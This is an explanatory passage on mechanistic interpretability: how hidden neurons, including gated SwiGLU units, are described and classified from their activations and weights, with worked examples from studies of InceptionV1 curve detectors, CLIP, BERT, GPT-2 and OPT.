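# Classifying hidden neurons by their responses and tracing concepts through the layers of a neural network

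## What a hidden neuron computes

An artificial neural network, such as an image classifier or a large language model, is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Because developers don't choose these settings themselves, they don't know what most of the neurons do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies this. Much of the work involves describing and classifying individual neurons, and tracing how a concept in the input travels through the network until it affects the output.

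### Layers, weights and tokens

Neurons are arranged in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden because their values appear in neither. A hidden neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, the nonlinearity. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input.

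In an example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), the previous layer supplies the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The nonlinearity is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without the nonlinearity a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not.

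In a convolutional image network, the same small set of weights slides across the picture and produces a map, called a channel, with one number per location. Some researchers reserve the word "neuron" for a single location in the map, but in the studies that Feucht and Bau discuss, it mostly means the whole channel.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of transformer blocks then revises these vectors. After the last block, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Each block has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which contains the hidden neurons.

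### The plain neuron

Let x be the vector that reaches an MLP layer at one token position. A plain neuron computes

a = f(r·x + b)

and adds the vector a·w to a running total for that position, the residual stream. Here r is the read vector, made of the neuron's input weights. The product r·x multiplies the two vectors number by number and sums the results, so for vectors of a given length it is largest when x points in the same direction as r. The constant b shifts the threshold, f is the nonlinearity, and w is the write vector. If a = 4 and w = (0.5, −1, 0), the neuron adds (2, −4, 0). If a = 0, it adds nothing. The input changes how much of w the neuron adds, but w itself is the same on every input, and later layers have no other access to the neuron.

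With ReLU, a is never negative, so a plain ReLU neuron either adds some amount of w or does nothing. An analyst can describe it by the inputs that activate it most strongly without losing much information.

### The gated neuron and its two poles

Most current language models use a more complicated unit. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested MLP layers in which every neuron has two read vectors. One gives a gate value, g = r₁·x, and the other gives a second value, u = r₂·x. In the variant called SwiGLU the activation is

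a = SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

SiLU, also known as Swish, is a smoothed ReLU. It stays close to g when g is large and positive and close to zero when g is large and negative. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

The extra read vector adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. Log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, still fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now a standard part of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Google's Gemma models use a close variant.

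The product of two values makes the sign of the activation less simple than in a ReLU neuron:

| g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 | adds 5.7·w |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 | subtracts 5.7·w |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | adds 0.54·w |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | subtracts 0.54·w |

With the gate open at g = 3, the sign of u determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its write vector. The inputs that make u positive can be quite different in kind from those that make it negative, so one neuron can respond to two kinds of input with opposite outputs. Each sign of the activation is a pole and needs its own description. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) therefore gives two descriptions per neuron. It uses the rule that the gate determines whether the neuron fires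 and the other read vector determines the sign. This rule holds for the first two rows of the table but fails for the last two, where the negative gate reverses the sign.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in layer 30 of the language model OLMo-7B that is active when the model is not yet predicting the word "when". If time-related words are likely, the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". If they are not, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. A positive activation therefore does not mean that a neuron promotes something. The sign is also partly a convention, since reversing both r₂ and w leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

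Many analysts have treated SiLU as if it were ReLU and ignored the small values in the last two rows. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether such values matter by setting negative gate values to zero in the few neurons per layer whose gate values departed furthest from a bell curve. Treating 2% of neurons this way doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and treating 5% did the same in Qwen3 8B. Even at 1%, accuracy on grammar tests dropped sharply, while the same treatment of randomly chosen neurons did far less damage. Negative gate values therefore matter a great deal in some neurons, though the random control suggests that they matter little in an ordinary neuron. Because a negative gate value can produce an activation of either sign, the experiment does not measure the importance of the negative pole.

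### The residual stream

Each token position has its own residual stream. It starts as the token's initial vector, and every block adds to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

stream after a block = stream before it + attention output + MLP output.

Attention moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. An MLP layer applies the same neurons to each token's vector separately. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the neurons at "is" can respond to France only after an attention layer has brought information about it from the earlier position.

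Because the stream is a sum, a late neuron can read what a much earlier one wrote. Suppose neuron A in layer 5 has activation 4, and neuron B is in layer 20. The vector that B reads contains 4·w_A plus everything other components have added, so B's weighted sum contains 4 × (r_B·w_A). If the dot product of B's read vector and A's write vector is 0.5, A contributes 2 to B's sum, despite the fourteen blocks between them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call such a product of output and input weights a virtual weight, and note that information persists in the stream until some layer deletes it.

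This arithmetic ignores the rescaling that models apply to the stream before each layer reads it, so the contribution of 2 is correct only up to a scaling factor. If B is a gated neuron, it has two read vectors and therefore two virtual weights from A. A large virtual weight shows only that A could influence B, because the connection has no effect if the two neurons never fire on the same text.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. By contrast, the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron's activation separately. This is a reason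 to examine neurons one at a time, though it doesn't guarantee that each will make sense. When Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, the sets they found among neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those they found among the coordinates of the MLP layer's output.

### Concepts, mixed neurons and features

A concept is a property of the input or upcoming output that a person can name, such as the text being in French, the subject being plural, or the next word naming a place. A network may represent a concept with one neuron, several neurons, or a direction in the activation space of many neurons.

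A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues found two in the image classifier ResNet50. One fired for lipstick and wild boars, and the other for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites these as typical examples.

Superposition is a proposed explanation for this mixing, though researchers dispute how much of it superposition accounts for. The hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a name for it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. The network stored only the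 two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but it stored more than two when each was rarely active.

Simple geometry shows why it matters that features are rarely active. If five features have directions spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31. One active feature of strength 1 therefore registers as 0.31 on each neighbour, which a negative bias followed by ReLU can remove. If the features on either side of an inactive one are both active at strength 1, the inactive feature registers as 0.62, which is harder to remove.

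A dictionary feature is a direction learned by a second model that researchers train to break a network's activations into sparse parts, only a few of which are active on any given input. The best-known such model, the sparse autoencoder, expands an activation vector into a much longer list of mostly zeros and then reconstructs the original vector from that list. A transcoder instead learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, and a crosscoder covers several layers at once.

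### Ablation, attribution and KL divergence

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero or an average to see what changes. In one image network that Feucht and Bau describe, zeroing a single unit that responds to snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%.

The value used to replace a neuron's activation can decide the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%. Giving them the values they had taken on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activations hardly varied between questions. The answer depended on this nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about the particular city.

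Attribution estimates how much one component contributed to another or to the output. It is usually calculated from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass can score every neuron, whereas ablating them one by one takes a separate run for each. Researchers therefore often use attribution to pick candidates and ablation to check them.

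KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q it is the sum, over all outcomes, of P·ln(P/Q), and it is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and an ablation changes both to 0.5. The divergence is

0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

If the probabilities had moved only to 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence would be 0.037. The top answer would still be "Paris", so a count of changed answers would miss the effect. The order of P and Q matters, and swapping them in the first example gives 0.511.

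### Describing a neuron and following a concept

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish research that starts from a component and looks for its role from research that starts from a concept and looks for the components that represent it. Describing what a neuron does is research of the first kind. The analyst varies the input to find what makes the neuron's activation strongly positive or strongly negative, then examines what the neuron outputs and which later parts of the network use that output. Tracing a concept is research of the second kind, in which the analyst follows the concept from layer to layer, across many neurons and often across token positions.

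Classifying neurons by their responses does not by itself show how concepts pass through the layers, or vice versa. A neuron may respond only to French text and still have no influence on how the model completes a particular French sentence. A concept can also stay in the residual stream for ten layers before any neuron acts on it.

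## Recording what a neuron responds to

To find out what a neuron responds to, an analyst runs the network on a large and varied set of inputs and records the neuron's activation for each one, including weak and negative values. The analyst then looks at random examples from every level of activation. If these suggest a hypothesis, the analyst tests it by changing one property of the input while holding the rest fixed. Finally, the analyst compares the results with the neuron's weights, which determine its response to inputs outside the set as well.

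It often helps to store the pre-activation as well, which is the weighted sum before the nonlinearity. After ReLU, an input that almost fired the neuron looks the same as one that strongly inhibited it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives an example from a language model in which most weights are zero. One neuron's pre-activation averages −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Its highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur mostly on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered", and its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, mostly on "is" and "are". The model uses GELU, a smoothed ReLU that maps −7 to almost exactly zero, so the neuron outputs almost nothing on "is", and its lowest values show only which inputs keep it inactive. A gated neuron, by contrast, can have large negative activations, so its lowest values show a second set of inputs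 that it responds to.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

In an unusually thorough 2020 study, researchers examined ten neurons in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. The neurons all fire for curves, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The researchers treated a whole channel as one neuron and recorded its response to image patches just large enough to fill its field of view.

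Most of the manual work concerned one neuron, 3b:379. Its pre-activation averaged about −200 and was positive in only 11% of cases. Positive values became exponentially less frequent as they increased, so strong activations were very rare. The team drew random images from different parts of the range. The strongest activations came from curves at the preferred orientation, and weak positive ones from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

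Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks rather than curves. To see which parts of an image had raised the neuron's total, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, and they found that the curves had raised it.

One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each activation band, and the four groups separated cleanly by activation strength. The researcher had labelled some images that activated the neuron as unrelated, but many of these contained faint curves that the researcher had missed.

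A sample with equal numbers of images from each activation band doesn't show how rarely the neuron fires strongly. In the full image collection, most images classed as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team put this down at least partly to labelling errors, since even a small error rate among the vast number of weak responses produces more mislabelled images than there are strong responses. To account for rarity, they multiplied each activation by its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the neuron's average output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible but was only partly checked.

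The next experiments varied one property at a time. The researchers rotated natural images and plotted each neuron's response against the angle. Every neuron's response peaked around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, the next one's rose. Together the ten neurons covered most of the circle, and neurons that respond to double curves help fill the few gaps.

Photographs aren't labelled with curvature, so the team also drew artificial curves. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour made little difference, and the neuron responded to a wide range of radii. It responded to more orientations when the curve was tightly bent, because a tight arc contains more directions than a shallow one, and a full circle contains them all. Angles made of two straight lines activated the neuron less than curves did,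 and the neuron's response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. This counts against the idea that the neuron would respond equally well to any shape with the right orientation. The drawings also exposed a weakness, as barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations.

The researchers expected studying the curve detectors to take a week, but it took months. Nobody can repeat that work by hand for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a language model.

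### Labelling a CLIP neuron at every strength

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of labelling on much more abstract neurons in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. One neuron near the end of CLIP's image network responds to photographs and caricatures of Donald Trump and to his political slogans.

The team divided the neuron's range, from its most negative to its most positive value, into equal bands and drew the same number of images from each. They had to check millions of images to fill the extreme bands. A labeller who could not see the activations then sorted about 650 of the images into categories. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump. The neuron fired more weakly for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

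The negative end included some musicians and video games, along with images related to black and gay rights. Only four images in the sample were in the last category, so the team collected twenty more through an image search, without looking at their activations first. These reliably measured roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The recorded values are pre-activations, so the neuron produces no output for such images.

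The 90% figure measures precision, the share of strongly activating images that fit the label. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all Trump images that activate the neuron, so a neuron that didn't respond to half of all Trump photographs could still score 90%. To address recall, Goh and colleagues also searched for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches and compared the neuron's median response to each person. This method depends on the search engine returning typical pictures.

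### Why the top examples mislead

A common shortcut is to look only at the ten or twenty inputs with the highest activations. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the top ten are one token in a billion. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that weaker activations often come from very different inputs, which the top examples don't reliably predict. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* similarly reports that in language models, different concepts tend to activate the same neuron in different ranges, with little overlap. A label based on the top range would miss the concepts below it. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) suggests that the shortcut may work better for the units of sparse autoencoders, which mix fewer concepts.

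The label a neuron gets can also depend on the choice of corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora and looked at the ten sentences from each corpus that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported events, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

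The researchers also had two annotators look for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without knowing whether each list held top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of the random selections, but also in 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. Most of the patterns came from the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme ones in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the neighbours change with the corpus.

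Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" to mean one coordinate of BERT's final-layer vector, not a hidden unit of an MLP layer. Such coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, so it is unsurprising that they did no better than random directions, and the experiment doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally arbitrary. A convincing list of top examples is still weak evidence, though, because a random direction can produce one too.

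The same study found some consistent meaning when the researchers looked beyond each neuron's strongest responses. They divided each neuron's range into fifths and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent across the range in all four corpora, far more pairs than chance would produce.

The illusion still influences the field. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list explanations that change with the dataset among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. Researchers now use far more text and test each description on inputs that weren't used to form it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. They treat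 both ends of a neuron's range as important and report that most of its influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is compatible with the warnings about top examples, because the top 3% of a 10-billion-token corpus contains 300 million tokens, far more than a list of ten top examples.

### Optimised images

A researcher can also create an input that fires a neuron, rather than search a collection for one. The usual method for images, feature visualization, starts from an arbitrary picture and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. This can separate the features that make a neuron fire from those that merely appear alongside them. If clocks fire a neuron only because they are round, the optimised image should contain curves but no clock hands. For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the method produced curves even when the researchers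 added a reward for images that differed from one another.

Optimising an image to activate a neuron works less well when the neuron responds to several kinds of image. Goh and colleagues note that the result may show only one kind, or mix several kinds into a picture that makes no sense. They partly solved this by steering the optimisation towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, identified a more serious problem by building networks whose optimised images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled ordinary photographs. This proves that the method can be fooled, but not that it misleads in unmodified networks. They then found that unmodified networks also process optimised images very differently from natural ones, and proved that the method is reliable only for a very small set of functions,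 which does not include neural networks in general.

Optimised images are now best treated as a source of hypotheses. The conclusions about curve detectors still hold because hand-labelled photographs and artificial drawings also supported them. A newer counterpart for language models is to have an AI model write ordinary text from a neuron's description. Tigges and colleagues found that texts written this way activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A person can read such text and judge whether it fits the description, which is often hard with an optimised image.

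### Finding what a neuron reads from its weights

A corpus shows only the responses that its texts trigger. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) relies much less on a corpus by working from the weights of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The method finds first-layer neurons that respond to the general character of the preceding text, such as its subject or dialect.

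The information about the preceding text reaches these neurons through attention. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens. To a good approximation, the weight that a head gives to token i is

pᵢ·cᵢ / D, where D = p₁·c₁ + p₂·c₂ + … + pₙ·cₙ.

Here pᵢ depends on the token's position and cᵢ on which token it is. The denominator D makes the weights add up to 1. It also makes the calculation difficult, because it depends on every token in the text.

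Some heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on the particular words. For these, D is an average over many tokens and changes little from one text to another. Gibson therefore measures D once, on a single calibration text, and treats it as a constant for six such heads. Each token t in the vocabulary then makes a fixed contribution k(t) to a given neuron, which follows from the weights. The combined input from the six heads is approximately

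p₁·k(x₁) + p₂·k(x₂) + … + pₙ·k(xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the text and p is now an average over the heads. Suppose that British spellings contribute 3 to some neuron, American spellings −3 and all other words nothing, and that every position has a weight of 0.01. A passage with six British spellings and one American one then adds 0.01 × (18 − 3) = 0.15 to the neuron's pre-activation.

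Gibson finds context-sensitive neurons by computing k for the whole vocabulary, with "the" as the current token at the middle of the model's context window. A neuron qualifies if its 20th-largest contribution, ignoring sign, exceeds a threshold. The analyst then reads the tokens with the highest and lowest contributions. For neuron 704, the highest come from tokens such as "British", "favour", "centre" and "programme", and the lowest from "program", "favor", "center" and "Texas". The neuron fires on Commonwealth English and not on American English. It had not fired on the calibration text, so recording its activations on that text would not have shown what it responds to.

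The method still needs checking against real activations. On 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the estimated and actual contributions of the six heads was 0.95, and the estimate left about 14% of the variance unexplained. The estimate is less accurate when a text has an unusual share of common words like "the" and "of", because D then differs from its value on the calibration text. For a neuron that responds to religious writing, it consistently underestimated the contribution from the Bible. A calibration text from the same domain should reduce these errors.

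Researchers have so far worked out this approach in detail only for the first layer of one small model. Deeper neurons receive a mixture of earlier outputs, and many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, encode position in a way that makes the separation into p and c much harder. For such models, analysts can combine weaker evidence from the weights with recorded examples. Avrahamy and colleagues give a language model a list of tokens derived from a neuron's weights and real texts that activate the neuron, then ask for one description that fits both.

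### Choices that change the answer

Two careful analysts can describe the same neuron differently, for example because they recorded it on different corpora. A neuron that responds to Commonwealth spelling may seem to respond to British politics if the only British texts in the corpus are news reports. Using several corpora helps, as does checking whether a pattern in the examples is also common in the whole corpus.

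A second reason is the threshold for counting an activation as a firing. A percentile threshold selects a fixed share of tokens, however often the neuron fires. If a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, the top 3% contains thirty times as many tokens as there are firings, and a random sample from it will be almost entirely noise. The threshold can instead be a fraction of the strongest activation, but then one outlier can make it too high. If a single token reaches 100 and no other exceeds 10, a threshold of one half leaves one example. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons and would respect each neuron's natural sparsity and range. That suits close study of a few neurons but makes it harder to compare thousands.

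Lowering the threshold also makes a neuron appear broader. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic when it fires strongly, and to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period when it fires more weakly.

The third choice is how much text to show around the token where the neuron fired. The Titanic neuron also seemed to have several unrelated functions, until Cammarata noticed that in many of these cases the next word was "boat". The tool had determined the context from the preceding text alone, so it missed this pattern. In a model that predicts the next token, the words that follow can reveal what a neuron was helping to predict. They cannot have caused the firing, though, because the model had not yet processed them. The actual next word may also differ from the model's prediction, so it is safer to record the model's predictions alongside the text.

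## Classifying neurons by the shape of their response

One way to classify a neuron is to plot its activations against some property of the input, such as the angle of a line or the position of a token, and look at the shape of the curve. Some neurons fire only when a particular word appears, some fire more strongly as the amount of some feature increases, and some never fire.

Researchers have no agreed list of response shapes. The eight types below come from several studies, which examined different networks and used different definitions. One neuron can belong to more than one type. Many of the examples come from two studies. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined the OPT language models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined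 mainly small GPT-2 models, which use GELU.

### Eight response shapes

Three numbers summarise how a neuron's activations are distributed over a large sample. The firing rate is the share of inputs on which the activation is above zero. If the activations a have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the other two are

skewness = average of ((a − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((a − μ)/σ)⁴.

Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long tail of high values. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and much higher when a few values lie very far from the mean.

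| Type | Statistical signature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Firing rate of zero on a large, varied sample | More than 70% of neurons in some layers of OPT-66B |
| Always on | Firing rate close to 100% | GPT-2 neurons with very high firing rates, mostly in the first quarter of the layers |
| On-off | Activations cluster at two levels | A GPT-2 neuron that fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma |
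| Graded ramp | Activation rises steadily with the property | GPT-2's Commonwealth English neuron, whose input rises with each British spelling |
| Band | High average activation in a middle range of the property, low on both sides | An InceptionV1 curve detector, plotted against orientation |
| Two-signed | Large activations on both sides of zero | The OLMo-7B neuron that promotes or suppresses "when" |
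| Several-peaked | Several clusters of activations; kurtosis is below 3 for two equal, well-separated ones | A GPT-2 unit with partly separate ranges for different news topics |
| Position-dependent | Firing rate changes with token position, whatever the text | Ten neurons in the second layer of OPT-125M |

The three summary numbers are rarely enough to identify a neuron's type. An on-off neuron that outputs 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a skewness of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98, but if it outputs 1 on half of all tokens, its skewness is 0 and its kurtosis is 1. A graded neuron that fires rarely can also have very high skewness and kurtosis, so the analyst still has to plot the activation against the property.

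Skewness and kurtosis also depend on whether they are computed from activations or pre-activations. If a neuron's pre-activations form a bell curve centred on zero, their skewness is 0, but ReLU sets the negative half to zero and raises the skewness to 1.6. Gurnee and colleagues used pre-activations, recorded on 100 million tokens. For most neurons, the skewness was about 0 and the kurtosis about 3, as in a bell curve.

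The exceptions were neurons that had a close counterpart in other copies of the model trained from different random initial weights. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium had such a counterpart. Their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very high, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one uncommon thing. Most had a clear interpretation.

### Why the shape depends on the axis

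A ReLU neuron computes ReLU(r·x + b), where r is its read vector. Suppose the vector x moves in a straight line from a starting point x₀, so that x = x₀ + t·d, where d is the direction and t measures how far x has moved. The pre-activation is then

r·x + b = (r·x₀ + b) + t·(r·d).

The pre-activation is a straight line in t with slope r·d, and ReLU replaces its negative part with zero. If x moves along the neuron's own read direction, then d = r and the slope is positive, so the activation is zero up to some point and then rises as a ramp. If x moves in the opposite direction, the activation ramps down to zero and stays there. If d is at right angles to r, the slope is zero and the activation never changes. The activation cannot rise and then fall along any straight line, so a single ReLU neuron cannot have a band-shaped response along any direction in the space it reads from.

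A band needs several neurons. Let s be some quantity that the network has already computed, and combine three ReLU neurons as

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2).

| s | ReLU(s) | −2·ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

The sum rises with slope 1 until s = 1, where the middle term adds a slope of −2 and the sum starts to fall with slope −1. At s = 2 the last term adds a slope of 1, and the sum stays at zero from then on. A neuron in a later layer can read this sum from the residual stream if its virtual weights from the three neurons are 1, −2 and 1. It then fires only when s is between 0 and 2, although its response along its own read direction is still a ramp.

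The same reasoning explains how a curve detector can be a band. As an image rotates, the previous layer's activation vector follows a curved path, which can approach the neuron's read direction and then move away from it. A gated neuron is less restricted because it multiplies two values. If its gate value is s and its other value is 2 − s, its activation at s = 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 0, 0.73, 0 and −2.86. Its positive pole is therefore a band, which the neuron produces on its own.

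The choice of property can also determine whether an analyst sees any pattern. The comma neuron in the table responds to the previous token, so a plot against the current token would show little. Gurnee and colleagues had several hundred automatic labels, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each neuron and label, they calculated how much knowing whether the label applied reduced the variance in the neuron's activation. After finding the comma neuron, they shifted all their labels by one token and found many more neurons that respond to the previous token, most often in layers 4 to 6.

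### Dead, token-detecting and positional neurons

Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron fired, which is unambiguous with ReLU because a neuron that doesn't fire outputs exactly zero. They ran the OPT models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics and legal documents. Dead neurons, which never fired on any of this text, were common in the first half of the network and absent from the second half. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often.

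The researchers left open the possibility that a neuron that stays silent for 20 million tokens responds to something very rare. They suggest that early layers detect simple patterns, such as individual words, and that these are few enough for many of them to have their own neurons in a large model. Small details of the architecture matter too. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, and it was the only one that rescaled its vectors after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. In a model with SiLU, activations are rarely exactly zero, so an analyst has to choose a threshold before calling a neuron dead.

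Many of the early neurons that did fire were token detectors. To qualify, a neuron had to meet three conditions:

- At most five tokens account for at least 95% of its firings.
- The neuron fires at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears.
- The tokens that pass this test together account for at least 95% of its firings.

The second condition measures recall and the third measures precision, so this is a stricter standard than a list of top examples. The researchers left out the token that marks the start of a text, because it caused most of the firings of many neurons. OPT-66B had 5,351 token detectors. One in layer 5 responds to "weather" and its variants, with or without a capital letter or a preceding space. Each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not, and together the detectors covered more than 10,000 tokens. Results for sequences of two and three tokens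 were similar. Because the researchers ignored the strength of each firing, a detector that appears to be either on or off in this test may still fire more or less strongly depending on the context.

Other neurons responded to position. If f is a neuron's overall firing rate, fₚ its firing rate at position p, and T the number of positions, the mutual information between firing and position is the average over all T positions of

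fₚ·ln(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ)·ln((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)).

The score is zero if the firing rate is the same everywhere. A neuron that always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that fires 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second scores only 0.02. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05 on texts of 2,048 tokens.

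This threshold favours neurons that fire often. A neuron that fires only at the first ten positions depends entirely on position, yet it scores just 0.03. It fires so rarely that its output is already easy to predict, so knowing the position adds little information. The count of positional neurons therefore probably leaves out some that very clearly depend on position.

The most precise positional neurons fire in certain ranges of positions and are silent elsewhere, regardless of the text. In the second layer of OPT-125M, ten such neurons have similar patterns, shifted relative to one another, that together cover every position. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had none of these precise neurons, and their positional neurons had broader patterns, such as firing only after a certain point. When the researchers trained their own 125-million-parameter models, the precise neurons appeared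 after 300,000 training steps but not after 150,000. A model trained without explicit information about position still developed positional neurons, but only the broader kinds.

### On-off and graded signals in the same neuron

A ReLU neuron carries two signals: whether it fires and, if so, how strongly. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) tested how well each signal identifies the class of an image. They trained ReLU networks without convolutions or a residual stream to recognise handwritten digits and clothing. In the first two hidden layers, most neurons fired on some images from several classes. In the deeper layers, a neuron typically fired on almost every image in a class or on none.

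The researchers then built three classifiers from the neurons in each layer. The on-off classifier uses only how often each neuron fired on each class during training. Suppose there are two equally common classes, sandals and coats, and a neuron fires on 90% of sandals and 20% of coats. If the neuron fires on a new image, the probability that the image is a sandal is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. If it doesn't fire, the probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11. The continuous classifier estimates how likely the neuron's exact pre-activation is for each class. The combined classifier uses the exact value when the neuron fires and the on-off estimate when it doesn't. Each classifier multiplies its estimates across all the neurons in a layer, as if the neurons were independent.

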